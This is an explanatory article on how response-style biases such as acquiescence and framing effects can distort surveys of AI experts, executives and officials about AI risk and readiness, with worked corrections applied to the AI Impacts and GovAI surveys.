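# Response-style biases in surveys of experts, executives and officials about AI risk and readiness

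## What are response-style biases, and which AI surveys can they affect?

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way, such as agreeing or choosing extreme options, whatever the question is about. It is one source of response bias, which Kieruj and Moors define as any influence on an answer other than the concept the researcher intends to measure. Question wording is another source, and it may have a large effect. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116.

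In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both dates but do not know what explains the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should happen close together. If they are the same event, the difference comes from how the team asked about it. But respondents may also think tasks and occupations are less closely connected than the definitions imply.

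People cite surveys of experts as evidence of how dangerous AI is, and surveys of executives and officials as evidence of how well prepared institutions are. In both cases, the published numbers reflect how respondents tend to answer survey questions as well as what they believe.

### What goes into an answer

*Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* describes answering as two steps: the respondent forms an opinion, then decides which point on the scale stands for it. A simple model of the result is:

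recorded answer = belief + effect of the question + answering style + chance error

Question effects are shifts in answers caused by wording, answer options or question order, and they apply to everyone who gets that version. Response style is the respondent's own habit of answering. It deserves a separate term because, as *Validity of Three IRT Models* notes, past research has found such habits to be stable over time and consistent across questionnaires. Chance error covers the slips and moods that would make the same person answer a little differently next week, as well as the luck of who ends up in the sample.

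Chance errors point in all directions, so they tend to cancel when analysts average many answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of respondents halves it. The effects of the question and of the average answering style do not cancel, because they shift answers in the same direction in every sample. In a hypothetical survey, policy specialists' true average agreement with a proposal is 3.2 on a five-point scale, but flattering wording adds 0.3 and a general habit of agreeing adds 0.2, so the survey records about 3.7. If σ is 1, increasing the number of respondents from 100 to 2,500 reduces the standard error from 0.1 to 0.02, but the survey's average still centers on 3.7 instead of 3.2.

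Similarly, when the real survey grew from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, the confidence band around the forecast for machines doing every task narrowed. Grace and colleagues warn that the larger sample is the reason and that respondents' predictions had not converged. The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations was more than sixty years in both waves.

The model is rough. The effect of answering style depends on the belief, rather than adding a fixed amount to every answer. Someone who favours the ends of a scale turns a mild 4 into a 5 and a mild 2 into a 1, so the average may hardly change while the share of strongest answers grows. The model's first term also assumes that the respondent already holds a belief. A researcher who has never thought about the automation of all labour may form one only when asked, and the question's wording then influences the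 belief itself as well as distorting how it is reported.

Respondents can also report their beliefs accurately and still be wrong. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated forecasting survey that began in 2025. In one round, its median expert expected the best AI systems to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts may have reported exactly what they believed. If so, their beliefs were too low, and a better questionnaire would not have fixed the error.

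### The main biases

*Response Styles in Survey Research* (2012), a literature review, classes response styles as a source of systematic error. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says, matters most for agree-or-disagree questions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed, but some unknown part of that agreement may be due to acquiescence. *Clusters of cultures* reports that, among the general public, acquiescence is more common in older and less educated people and varies between countries. AI researchers may therefore be less prone to it than most people, though it could still vary by country in an international sample of them.

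Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of a scale. Grace and colleagues offered four levels of concern about eleven AI scenarios, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". A respondent with this tendency would tick "extreme" where an equally worried respondent ticks "substantial". The study's main ranking combines the top two levels, which removes most of the problem because moving from "substantial" to "extreme" does not change the total.

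Midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle option. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* notes that it requires a scale with an odd number of options, so it cannot affect the question with four levels of concern. It is more plausible in answers to the question of whether AI-driven research would set off an explosive acceleration of technology. The median respondent rated the argument for this at "even chance (41-60%)", which could reflect a considered judgement or people without a view choosing the middle option.

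Social desirability bias is respondents' tendency to give answers that they, their peers, their employer or the surveyor will approve of. Unlike a response style, it depends on the content of the question, because respondents have to recognize which answer looks good. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleged that many executives and senior researchers phrase their fears for the press "to sound sensible". If they did the same in a questionnaire, their answers would understate their fear.

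A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should make no difference. For instance, a survey can name a future year and ask for the probability that a milestone has happened by then (a fixed-years question), or name a probability and ask for the year (a fixed-probabilities question). A perfectly consistent forecaster would give the same forecast either way, but AI researchers give later dates when the question names the year.

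### Separating the question from the respondent

The standard tool for finding a framing effect is the split ballot, an experiment within a survey in which randomly chosen halves of the sample get different versions of a question. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, the halves have the same beliefs and the same habits on average, and subtraction removes both:

difference between halves = effect of version A − effect of version B + chance error

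This holds as long as the habits can affect both versions equally. A split ballot can also show that a difference in wording didn't affect the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half of the respondents to that question saw an additional example of such research, about bias in AI. The example made no difference, so the team pooled the answers. When two versions do produce different answers, a split ballot cannot establish which is closer to what respondents believe. It also misses any habit that both versions trigger equally, such as acquiescence when both halves get a statement to agree with.

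All of these errors arise in the answers people give. Errors can also come from who answers, even if every respondent reports their beliefs accurately, and better question wording does not reduce them. The sampling frame, the list from which respondents are invited, may omit some people whose views matter. For example, a list of published authors leaves out engineers who never publish. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who do not.

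The two sorts of error are hard to tell apart after the fact. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median was 5%. Much of the difference is probably because people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to resemble AI researchers in general. But the organisers also added a condition to the question, replaced free numerical answers with bands, and asked it more than two years later.

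Comparisons over time have the same problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, but the question was which speed would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and stopping was not an option. Opinion may well have shifted, but we can't tell by how much from these two percentages.

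### Three kinds of survey

Researchers' forecasts of dates and probabilities are most exposed to framing effects. Acquiescence has little scope to affect these forecasts, because a request for a year contains no statement to agree with. Extreme and midpoint responding can both affect surveys that measure researchers' attitudes on rating scales.

Open questions avoid response scales. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included the question "What worries you most about AI?" In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests they are not. But the word "most" prompts respondents to name their top worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and worries most about misinformation fits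 both this result and the AI Impacts one, so the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest.

Surveys of policy specialists often ask how far respondents agree with each of a list of proposed safeguards. That format encourages acquiescence, especially when every item is worded in the same direction. Ranking is one way to avoid this, since respondents can't put every item first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that used rankings, in which 72% of respondents placed adversarial misuse among the top three threats to US national security. Delphi studies carry a different risk, because participants typically see a summary of the group's answers before they rate again, which can draw them towards the majority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*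 (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

Executives and officials supply readiness self-ratings, which are their own judgements of how prepared their organisation or government is for AI. They may be responsible for the work they are rating, so social desirability bias is the obvious danger. "Prepared" also has no agreed meaning, so two agencies with identical safeguards may score themselves a 2 and a 4. IST kept all individual responses confidential and published only aggregates and unattributed quotes. This should ease respondents' fear of an employer's disapproval, but it does less to counter their wish to think well of their own work.

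### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most of the measurements of framing effects among AI researchers come from AI Impacts' survey, which Katja Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, her team listed everyone who had published in the previous year at five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed the 20,066 of about 21,800 people whose addresses they could find, and 15% responded. The 2022 wave went only to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that worry about AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

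Each respondent was then randomly assigned a set of questions. Half got fixed-years questions throughout, and the other half got fixed-probabilities questions. Respondents were also randomly assigned to estimate when either all tasks or all occupations would be automated. Three random groups each saw a different wording of the extinction question, and each person estimated the timing of only four of 39 specific tasks. A single question therefore has far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, although some critics took the low counts as a sign of mass skipping.

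Before publishing the forecasts, the team fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement calls, so a date such as 2047 depends on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016. If a question biases answers by the same amount in two waves, the bias cancels out when one wave is subtracted from the other. Changes between waves are therefore more trustworthy than the levels in any one wave, provided that similar people reply each time. The evidence for that similarity is fairly good for 2022 and 2023, because authors from the two original conferences who replied in 2023 held views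 very similar to those of the whole 2023 sample.

Results are public for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but appears not to have published any by December 2026.

People regularly cite the survey's figures in policy arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The campaign site If Anyone Builds It quotes the 2022 figure, 48%, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the 2047 date and warns that other framings produced substantially different results.

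## How much do agree-or-disagree questions inflate agreement among AI experts?

Most measurements of acquiescence come from the general public, where the habit adds roughly 5 to 15 percentage points to agreement with a typical statement. Nobody seems to have measured it among AI experts. If they are similar, it hardly matters when 85% of them agree with something, but it could account for about a fifth of the agreement when 36% do.

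### Why people agree

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than a hundred studies in which some respondents agreed with just about any assertion. They list three explanations, each supported by some evidence, including politeness and deference. Some people say yes because they dislike friction. Respondents who feel lower in status than the researcher may also go along with a statement because it looks like something the researcher believes.

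The third is satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. People tend to look first for reasons why a statement might be true. A respondent who is tired or in a hurry finds one and ticks "agree" before thinking of any reasons against the statement. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick proposed this account in 1991. It predicts more acquiescence in long questionnaires and on subjects where respondents have no settled view.

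### How large the effect is

A split ballot can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the statement should equal the share disagreeing with its opposite, apart from chance error. If the first share is larger, the gap is the estimate of acquiescence.

Hill and Roberts's *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025) compared original and reversed wordings of 53 questions about conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts, using samples in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief under the original wording than under the reversed one. In one of the larger gaps, 64% endorsed the statement that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's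 server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the reversed version. Another item closely resembles the statements in surveys about AI governance because it is about what somebody should do. On that item, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one.

As satisficing would predict, the gaps were generally larger in China, where many of the questions concerned American conspiracy theories that respondents may never have heard of.

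Studies from *The American Voter* in 1960 to Schuman and Presser's experiments in 1981 regularly found that less educated respondents acquiesce more, but that link is now less certain. Hill and Roberts at first found the same pattern. Other researchers then noticed that the survey vendor had coded 14 respondents' education as −3105. With those values removed, the relationship reversed, and the most educated respondents seemed to acquiesce most.

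*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a repeat of the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. On the original panel, agreement rose by about 12 points when the statement was worded in the original direction, close to the 15 points in the 2020 data, and people who claimed postgraduate degrees again acquiesced most. On a panel with better quality control, the effect was only about 5 points, and education made no difference. The study concludes that the odd result for postgraduates came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom presumably didn't have the degrees they claimed.

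For AI experts, 5 points is probably the better starting guess, because researchers who answer a colleague's email aren't people who take surveys for money and lie about having a doctorate. But the newer evidence gives little reason to think their education makes them immune to inflated agreement.

### Fifty recommendations

Acquiescence could have substantially inflated agreement in a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The five-point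 scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and respondents could also choose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional.

All 50 statements recommend a practice. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Seven practices each had the agreement of 98% of respondents, including risk assessments before deployment, audits by third parties, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. A majority agreed with every practice but one.

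Deference seems unlikely to have made these experts agree, since those who allowed GovAI to name them include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and several senior figures at Google DeepMind. Politeness is a little more plausible, because the team acknowledges that its list of experts leaned towards people it knew. Satisficing is the most plausible of the three. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes and the average respondent gave about 45 ratings, or roughly one every 15 seconds. That may be enough time for someone who has thought about model audits for years, but it isn't enough to work out the drawbacks of an unfamiliar proposal.

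Some respondents did not agree automatically. A quarter chose "I don't know" for the statement that labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, although it sounds as worthy as the other 49 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many did not know what the term meant.

Staff of AI companies agreed more than any other group, with a mean rating of 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. They may favor these practices more, or they may have been endorsing what their employers already did or planned to do, since the team took some of the statements from the labs' current or planned practices. A stronger habit of agreeing would also raise their ratings, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

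The difference is also less certain than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics, a test using one observation per person could not produce a statistic above 325, but the published one is 325,295. The test must have treated every rating as a separate observation. Ratings from one person are not independent, partly because a habit of agreeing pushes them all in the same direction. No individual statement showed a significant difference between the groups, though samples this small could easily miss one.

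### A statement that most researchers rejected

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, used the same kind of question and got a very different result. Its results came from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The team left out a middle option so that people would decide which way they leaned, but respondents could decline to take a side, for example by calling the question ill-posed or saying they knew too little.

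Among respondents who took a side, 64% rejected the statement about AI decisions causing a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. People arguing about AI risk cite the 36% who agreed. Agreement in this survey varied with the content of the statements. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, while 82% agreed that industry would produce the most-cited papers of the next decade. Thirty percent agreed that funding and jobs in the field would collapse within 10 years, and 62% agreed that they would within 30 years. If most respondents had agreed with every statement, agreement could not have fallen as low as 17%.

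### Correcting the percentages

A simple model shows how much acquiescence could matter in the two surveys. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agrees with every statement, whatever it says, and everyone else answers according to their beliefs. If *t* is the true level of agreement, then:

observed agreement = a + (1 − a)t

t = (observed agreement − a) / (1 − a)

If *a*, the share of respondents who agree whatever the statement says, is 10%, the GovAI average falls from 85.2% to (85.2 − 10) / 90, or 83.6%. The language researchers' 36% falls to (36 − 10) / 90, or 28.9%. In this model, *a* equals the gap in a split ballot between the share who agree with a statement and the share who disagree with its opposite, so the public's gaps of 5 to 15 points imply values of *a* from 5% to 15%.

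| Share who agree with anything | GovAI average (observed 85.2%) | AI catastrophe plausible (observed 36%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| 10% | 83.6% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 82.6% | 24.7% |

The GovAI figure barely changes because most of the people who agree with everything would have agreed with these statements anyway. The inflation is a(1 − observed agreement) / (1 − a), which grows with the share of people who did not agree. Acquiescence therefore inflates agreement most for minority views, and the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe was a minority view in this survey.

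The surveys also give some evidence of how large *a* can be. Of the language researchers, 17% agreed with the statement about scaling. Anyone who agrees with everything must be among them, so *a* can't exceed 17% for this group, and true agreement with the catastrophe statement can't be below about 23%. The limit from the GovAI survey is looser. Its least popular proposal was that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models. Of those who answered this optional item, 13% disagreed, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 16% did not know, so about 42% agreed. Even if all of them would agree with anything, average true agreement across the 50 practices would still be about 74%.

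If people agree mainly when they are unsure, however, *a* will vary from statement to statement, and a limit taken from one may not hold for another. Language researchers know a lot about scaling language models and have probably spent less time thinking about catastrophes, so more of them may have agreed with the statement about catastrophes because they were unsure. The 23% therefore depends on the model and is not a firm minimum.

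Other features of the wording may have lowered the catastrophe figure. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to deploy the systems. The team concludes that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That may well be right, but serious concern is a broader belief than the one in the statement. The figure is more likely to overstate than understate how many researchers believe in a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

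### Agreement in principle

So acquiescence alone can't explain away the GovAI consensus. Vague wording is a bigger problem, and the correction above doesn't address it, because *t* is true agreement with the statement as written. If a statement is so mild that almost everyone sincerely accepts it, *t* will be high and quite accurate, but we would still learn little from it about what respondents would support in practice.

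GovAI's summary of the survey, *New Survey* (2023), lists all 50 statements, and many contain a word that makes disagreement difficult. For example, labs should set "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who wants very light restrictions can agree with the first of these as readily as someone who wants severe ones. Nobody disagreed with it, and its mean rating was 1.8. More definite proposals scored lower. Releasing powerful models in stages scored 1.3, and offering them only through an interface that the company controls scored 1.2, even though the wording was only that labs should "strongly consider" it. The proposal not to deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, which would have heavily burdened a leading company, scored 0.6.

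Schuett and colleagues write that the abstract framing of their statements probably raised agreement compared with statements specifying exactly how to carry out each practice. They regard the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies ideas with broad support that others can then make concrete. They also point out that the statements gave no dates. One respondent may have read "should" as meaning now, and another as meaning when AGI is close.

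This defence is reasonable if the survey is meant to produce a list of ideas worth developing, but it is weaker when somebody cites the survey as evidence that experts support a particular rule. The team also isn't entirely consistent about abstraction. It suggests that the statements on staged release and restricted access received weaker support because they were "too general", since the right approach depends on the circumstances. Generality would then explain both the high ratings and the lower ones. Both explanations could be true, because some people may fill in the details of a vague statement to their liking while others want to see the details before agreeing, but the survey did not ask anyone for their reasons.

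The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*). Both evaluators rated it highly, but one objected that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" without making respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The evaluations also raised the possibility that safety-minded people were over-represented, and that labs were endorsing statements drawn from their own practices.

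Schuett and colleagues also claim that their findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management. The survey results don't seem to support this, since the survey collected only opinions about what labs should do and no information about what they were doing. The researchers did look for public evidence of the labs' practices, and found no sign of the board risk committees or internal audit teams that respondents favoured. Their conclusion may be correct, but it rests on that search rather than on the level of agreement.

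### Statements that point both ways

Surveys can limit the effect of agreement bias by including statements that a worried respondent would reject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) collected answers from 111 people with AI training or experience, most of them academics, after emailing about 1,090. They rated nine statements that Field had derived from earlier interviews with AI researchers. Agreeing with five of these, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", signals less worry about AI, while agreeing with two others signals more. The remaining two, about whether AIs might deserve moral concern and whether existing methods can produce AGI, don't clearly signal either.

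The most quoted result is that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That overlap could come from acquiescence or from a sensible position, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. It therefore doesn't measure acquiescence.

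Removing a hypothetical 10% of respondents who agree with anything would lower the 77% to about 74% and the 43% to about 37%. These changes matter far less than the choice of which statement to quote, because one suggests a consensus about danger and the other suggests a field divided over whether the danger is exaggerated.

Field's comparison between groups is more reliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 for "overstated" and 4.71 for "should be concerned", while people in industry averaged 3.57 and 3.71. A group that was just more inclined to agree would score higher on both. The safety researchers scored much lower on the first and higher on the second, so the difference must come largely from what they believe, though there were only about ten of them.

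Field also finds that beliefs cluster into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Acquiescence could have contributed to this clustering. Agreement with any of the three statements that define the "tool" outlook counts as reassurance, so people who agree with everything would make the statements correlate even if the underlying beliefs were unrelated. Mixing the directions of the statements makes this habit easier to detect, but corrects for it only if the analysis uses the two directions to do so.

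### Asking about the thing itself

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the statement with an item-specific question, which asks directly about the quantity of interest and offers answers on a scale that fits it. For example, a survey can ask how often doctors discuss treatments with their patients, with answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", instead of asking whether people agree that doctors usually do so.

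This also makes the respondent's task simpler. To answer the agree-or-disagree version, people have to judge how often doctors discuss treatments, and then decide whether that counts as "usually". Disagreement is also ambiguous. Someone may disagree that they are "generally" happy because they are unhappy, or because they are *always* happy. The 64% of language researchers who rejected the catastrophe statement also had different reasons, with some objecting to the size of the disaster and others to the idea of AI making decisions.

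Saris and colleagues compared the formats in the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey. Respondents answered questions on the same subject in two formats about an hour apart, and random subgroups got different versions. From the correlations between the answers, the team estimated the *quality* of each question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in opinion. Quality is the product of reliability (freedom from chance error) and validity (freedom from the effects of the format). For the question about discussing treatments, the item-specific version had an average quality of 0.74 across 14 countries. The version with "usually" had a reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.62, so its quality was 0.37. The version with "rarely" had a quality of 0.20.

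The low validity is consistent with acquiescence, but Saris and colleagues note that other habits tied to the format could also explain it. In a second experiment, on people's jobs, item-specific questions again did better, with a quality of around 0.8 against 0.6 for statements rated from "not at all true" to "very true". Almost all of that difference came from reliability, so the format's advantage is partly that people find such questions easier to answer consistently. In Belgium, however, the statements did much better than the item-specific questions. Offering respondents more levels of agreement does not solve the problem, according to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*.

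The approach has spread well beyond these experiments. In *Much ado about acquiescence*, Lelkes and Weiss (2015) write that it is often proposed as a solution and that the American National Election Study had recently adopted it. *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (2022), a research review, recommends it for the social and medical sciences.

GovAI's statements could easily be rewritten as questions without an agree-or-disagree scale. The statement that labs should commission outside audits, for example, could become a question about how long a release should wait for an audit: not at all, up to a week, up to a month, up to six months, or however long the audit takes. This would remove the invitation to agree and address the Unjournal evaluator's complaint, because every answer would specify an acceptable delay. Experts who all "strongly agree" with audits might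 well give answers across the whole range.

Survey designers could ask how likely a catastrophe is, as some surveys of AI researchers do, though wording also affects the probabilities people give. Even a better format can't measure an opinion that the respondent doesn't have. In the European experiment, one question was about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, and its item-specific version had a quality of just 0.21. Saris and colleagues think this is because patients don't know how often it happens.

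## Does asking each question in both directions correct for this?

Asking each question in both directions corrects for this if the two versions are opposites and respondents read them carefully. Balanced keying means writing half the statements so that agreement shows more of an attitude and half so that it shows less. Someone who agrees with everything then scores in the middle of the scale instead of at the top. Balanced keying has changed the results of some studies. But reversed statements confuse some respondents, and their confusion is often hard to distinguish from the bias that researchers wanted to remove.

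### How the bias cancels

Suppose a policy specialist's real support for regulating AI is 4 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). With no bias, she would average 4 on statements in favour of regulation and 2 on statements against it. A habit of agreeing that adds 0.5 to every answer turns these averages into 4.5 and 2.5. The analyst reverses the second set by subtracting each answer from 6, so 2.5 becomes 3.5, and then takes the mean:

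(4.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 4

The habit raised both raw averages, but reversing one turns its +0.5 into −0.5. A questionnaire with only favourable statements would have given 4.5.

The same answers can also be used to measure the habit of agreeing. Without reversal, they average (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.5, or 0.5 above the midpoint. *Time Stability of Acquiescence as Estimated by Manifest and Latent Approaches* (Havan, Kohút and Halama, 2022) calls this kind of score the manifest approach. Its latent approach estimates the habit from a statistical model instead.

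The habit of agreeing with statements cancels out completely only if both directions get equal weight. In Field's survey, five statements pointed one way and two the other, so a simple total of those seven would keep three-sevenths of the habit's effect. Averaging each direction separately before combining them would fix this, though an average of two statements is noisy.

### Working with percentages

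Surveys of experts usually report the share who agree with a statement, and pairing the statement with its opposite can correct that share too. In a hypothetical survey, 80% agree that labs should notify the state before deploying a powerful model, and 35% agree that labs should be free not to. The two shares add up to 115%, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

With *a* again the share who agree with anything, and *t* true agreement:

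agree with the statement = a + (1 − a)t

agree with its opposite = a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

sum of the two = 1 + a

So *a* is 15%, and true agreement is (80 − 15) / 85, or about 76%.

This depends above all on the two statements being exact opposites, and here they may not be. Someone could sincerely agree with both if they think labs ought to notify the state but the law shouldn't force them to. If 10% of respondents hold that view, only 5% are agreeing out of habit, and true agreement is 75 / 95, or about 79%.

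Recommendations are especially easy to reverse badly. The opposite of "labs should notify the state" is "labs need not notify the state". "Labs should not notify the state" is a stronger claim, and anyone who thinks the choice doesn't matter will reject it as well as the original. If 80% agreed with "should" and 5% with "should not", the formula would put *a* at −15%, but a share of people can't be negative.

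The formula also assumes that everyone takes a side. If *a* is 15% but 10% of respondents choose a middle option on both statements, the sum falls by 10 points and an analyst would estimate *a* at 5%. In the GovAI survey, almost half of those who rated the least popular proposal took no side. People who disagree with everything lower the sum in the same way, so the method measures how much habitual agreement exceeds habitual disagreement.

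### The F-scale

Psychologists first argued seriously about one-directional questionnaires because of the F-scale, which Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published in 1950 to measure authoritarianism. It consisted of strongly worded opinions, and agreeing with any of them raised the score. A high score could therefore come from an authoritarian or from someone who agrees with most statements.

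In the 1950s several researchers wrote reversed versions of the statements and gave people both. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, report that scores on the original and reversed scales correlated at only 0.20. Two versions of a good measure should correlate strongly. But the low correlation doesn't prove that acquiescence caused it, because the reverse of a sweeping opinion can be just as sweeping, and a moderate person may reject both.

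Douglas Jackson and Samuel Messick then found signs of the same problem in the pattern of correlations in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire of true-or-false statements about oneself. But when other psychologists reversed the statements, the original and reversed versions correlated highly. One of them, Leonard Rorer, argued in 1965 that response styles were a myth.

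Part of Rorer's case was that different measures of acquiescence barely correlated, though we would expect them to if they all measured one habit. Later studies weakened this argument by measuring acquiescence as the total score on balanced scales, without reverse-scoring any items, and finding that people were consistent in it.

*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, concludes that response bias is a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI. The design of the authoritarianism scales may make it more likely. The article notes that they use ambiguous statements and score them all in one direction, and it interprets the bias as a response to uncertainty. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, likewise traces the original idea of acquiescence to statements that people don't know how to answer.

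If this is right, statements about what AI labs should do resemble the F-scale more than the MMPI. They are opinions, often vaguely worded, and survey designers tend to write them all in the same direction. An official who rates the statement "my agency has a written plan for AI incidents", by contrast, probably knows whether it has one. Balanced keying should therefore matter more for endorsements of policies than for concrete statements about readiness.

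### Estimating the habit with a model

Simple averaging treats every statement as an equally good measure of the attitude. Factor analysis relaxes this. It explains the correlations between answers by a few unobserved quantities, or factors, and lets each statement depend on them to a different degree. To handle acquiescence, analysts add a second factor:

answer = average for that statement + (weight × attitude) + habit of agreeing + chance error

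The weight is positive for favourable statements and negative for unfavourable ones, while the habit raises every answer equally. Jaak Billiet and McKee McClendon published a model of this kind in 2000, using balanced sets of statements on two subjects. In 2006, Alberto Maydeu-Olivares and Donna Coffman introduced random-intercept factor analysis, which uses the same equation for a single scale. It lets each respondent's answers start from a different level, or intercept.

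The model can separate the two factors because they affect correlations differently. Suppose answers to two favourable statements correlate at 0.5, and answers to a favourable and an unfavourable one correlate at −0.3. If every statement is equally good, then:

attitude + habit = 0.5

−attitude + habit = −0.3

Adding the equations gives 0.1 for the habit, and subtracting them gives 0.4 for the attitude. With a one-directional scale, the analyst has only the first equation and can't tell how much of the 0.5 comes from the habit. Aichholzer describes the extra correlation that acquiescence creates between statements as spurious.

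Analysts can also subtract each respondent's average from all of that respondent's answers before any other analysis. *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* compares an approach of this kind with the Billiet and McClendon model, a third method, and no correction. According to *Is Correcting for Acquiescence Increasing the External Validity of Personality Test Scores?* (Hernández-Dorado, Vigil-Colet and Lorenzo-Seva, 2021), most such procedures need a fully balanced scale, though some also work on unbalanced ones.

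The model assumes that the habit of agreeing raises every answer equally, which is a weak point. If the habit is stronger on obscure statements than on familiar ones, the model will correct too little on the obscure statements and too much on the familiar ones.

### When reversal changed the result

Primi (2024), in *True or False*, compared scores on scales of personal skills with results on a standardised test of language and mathematics. Each scale had three statements worded in each direction. Scores were related to test results almost twice as strongly when the analysis used only the reversed statements as when it used only the others. Correcting for acquiescence narrowed this gap.

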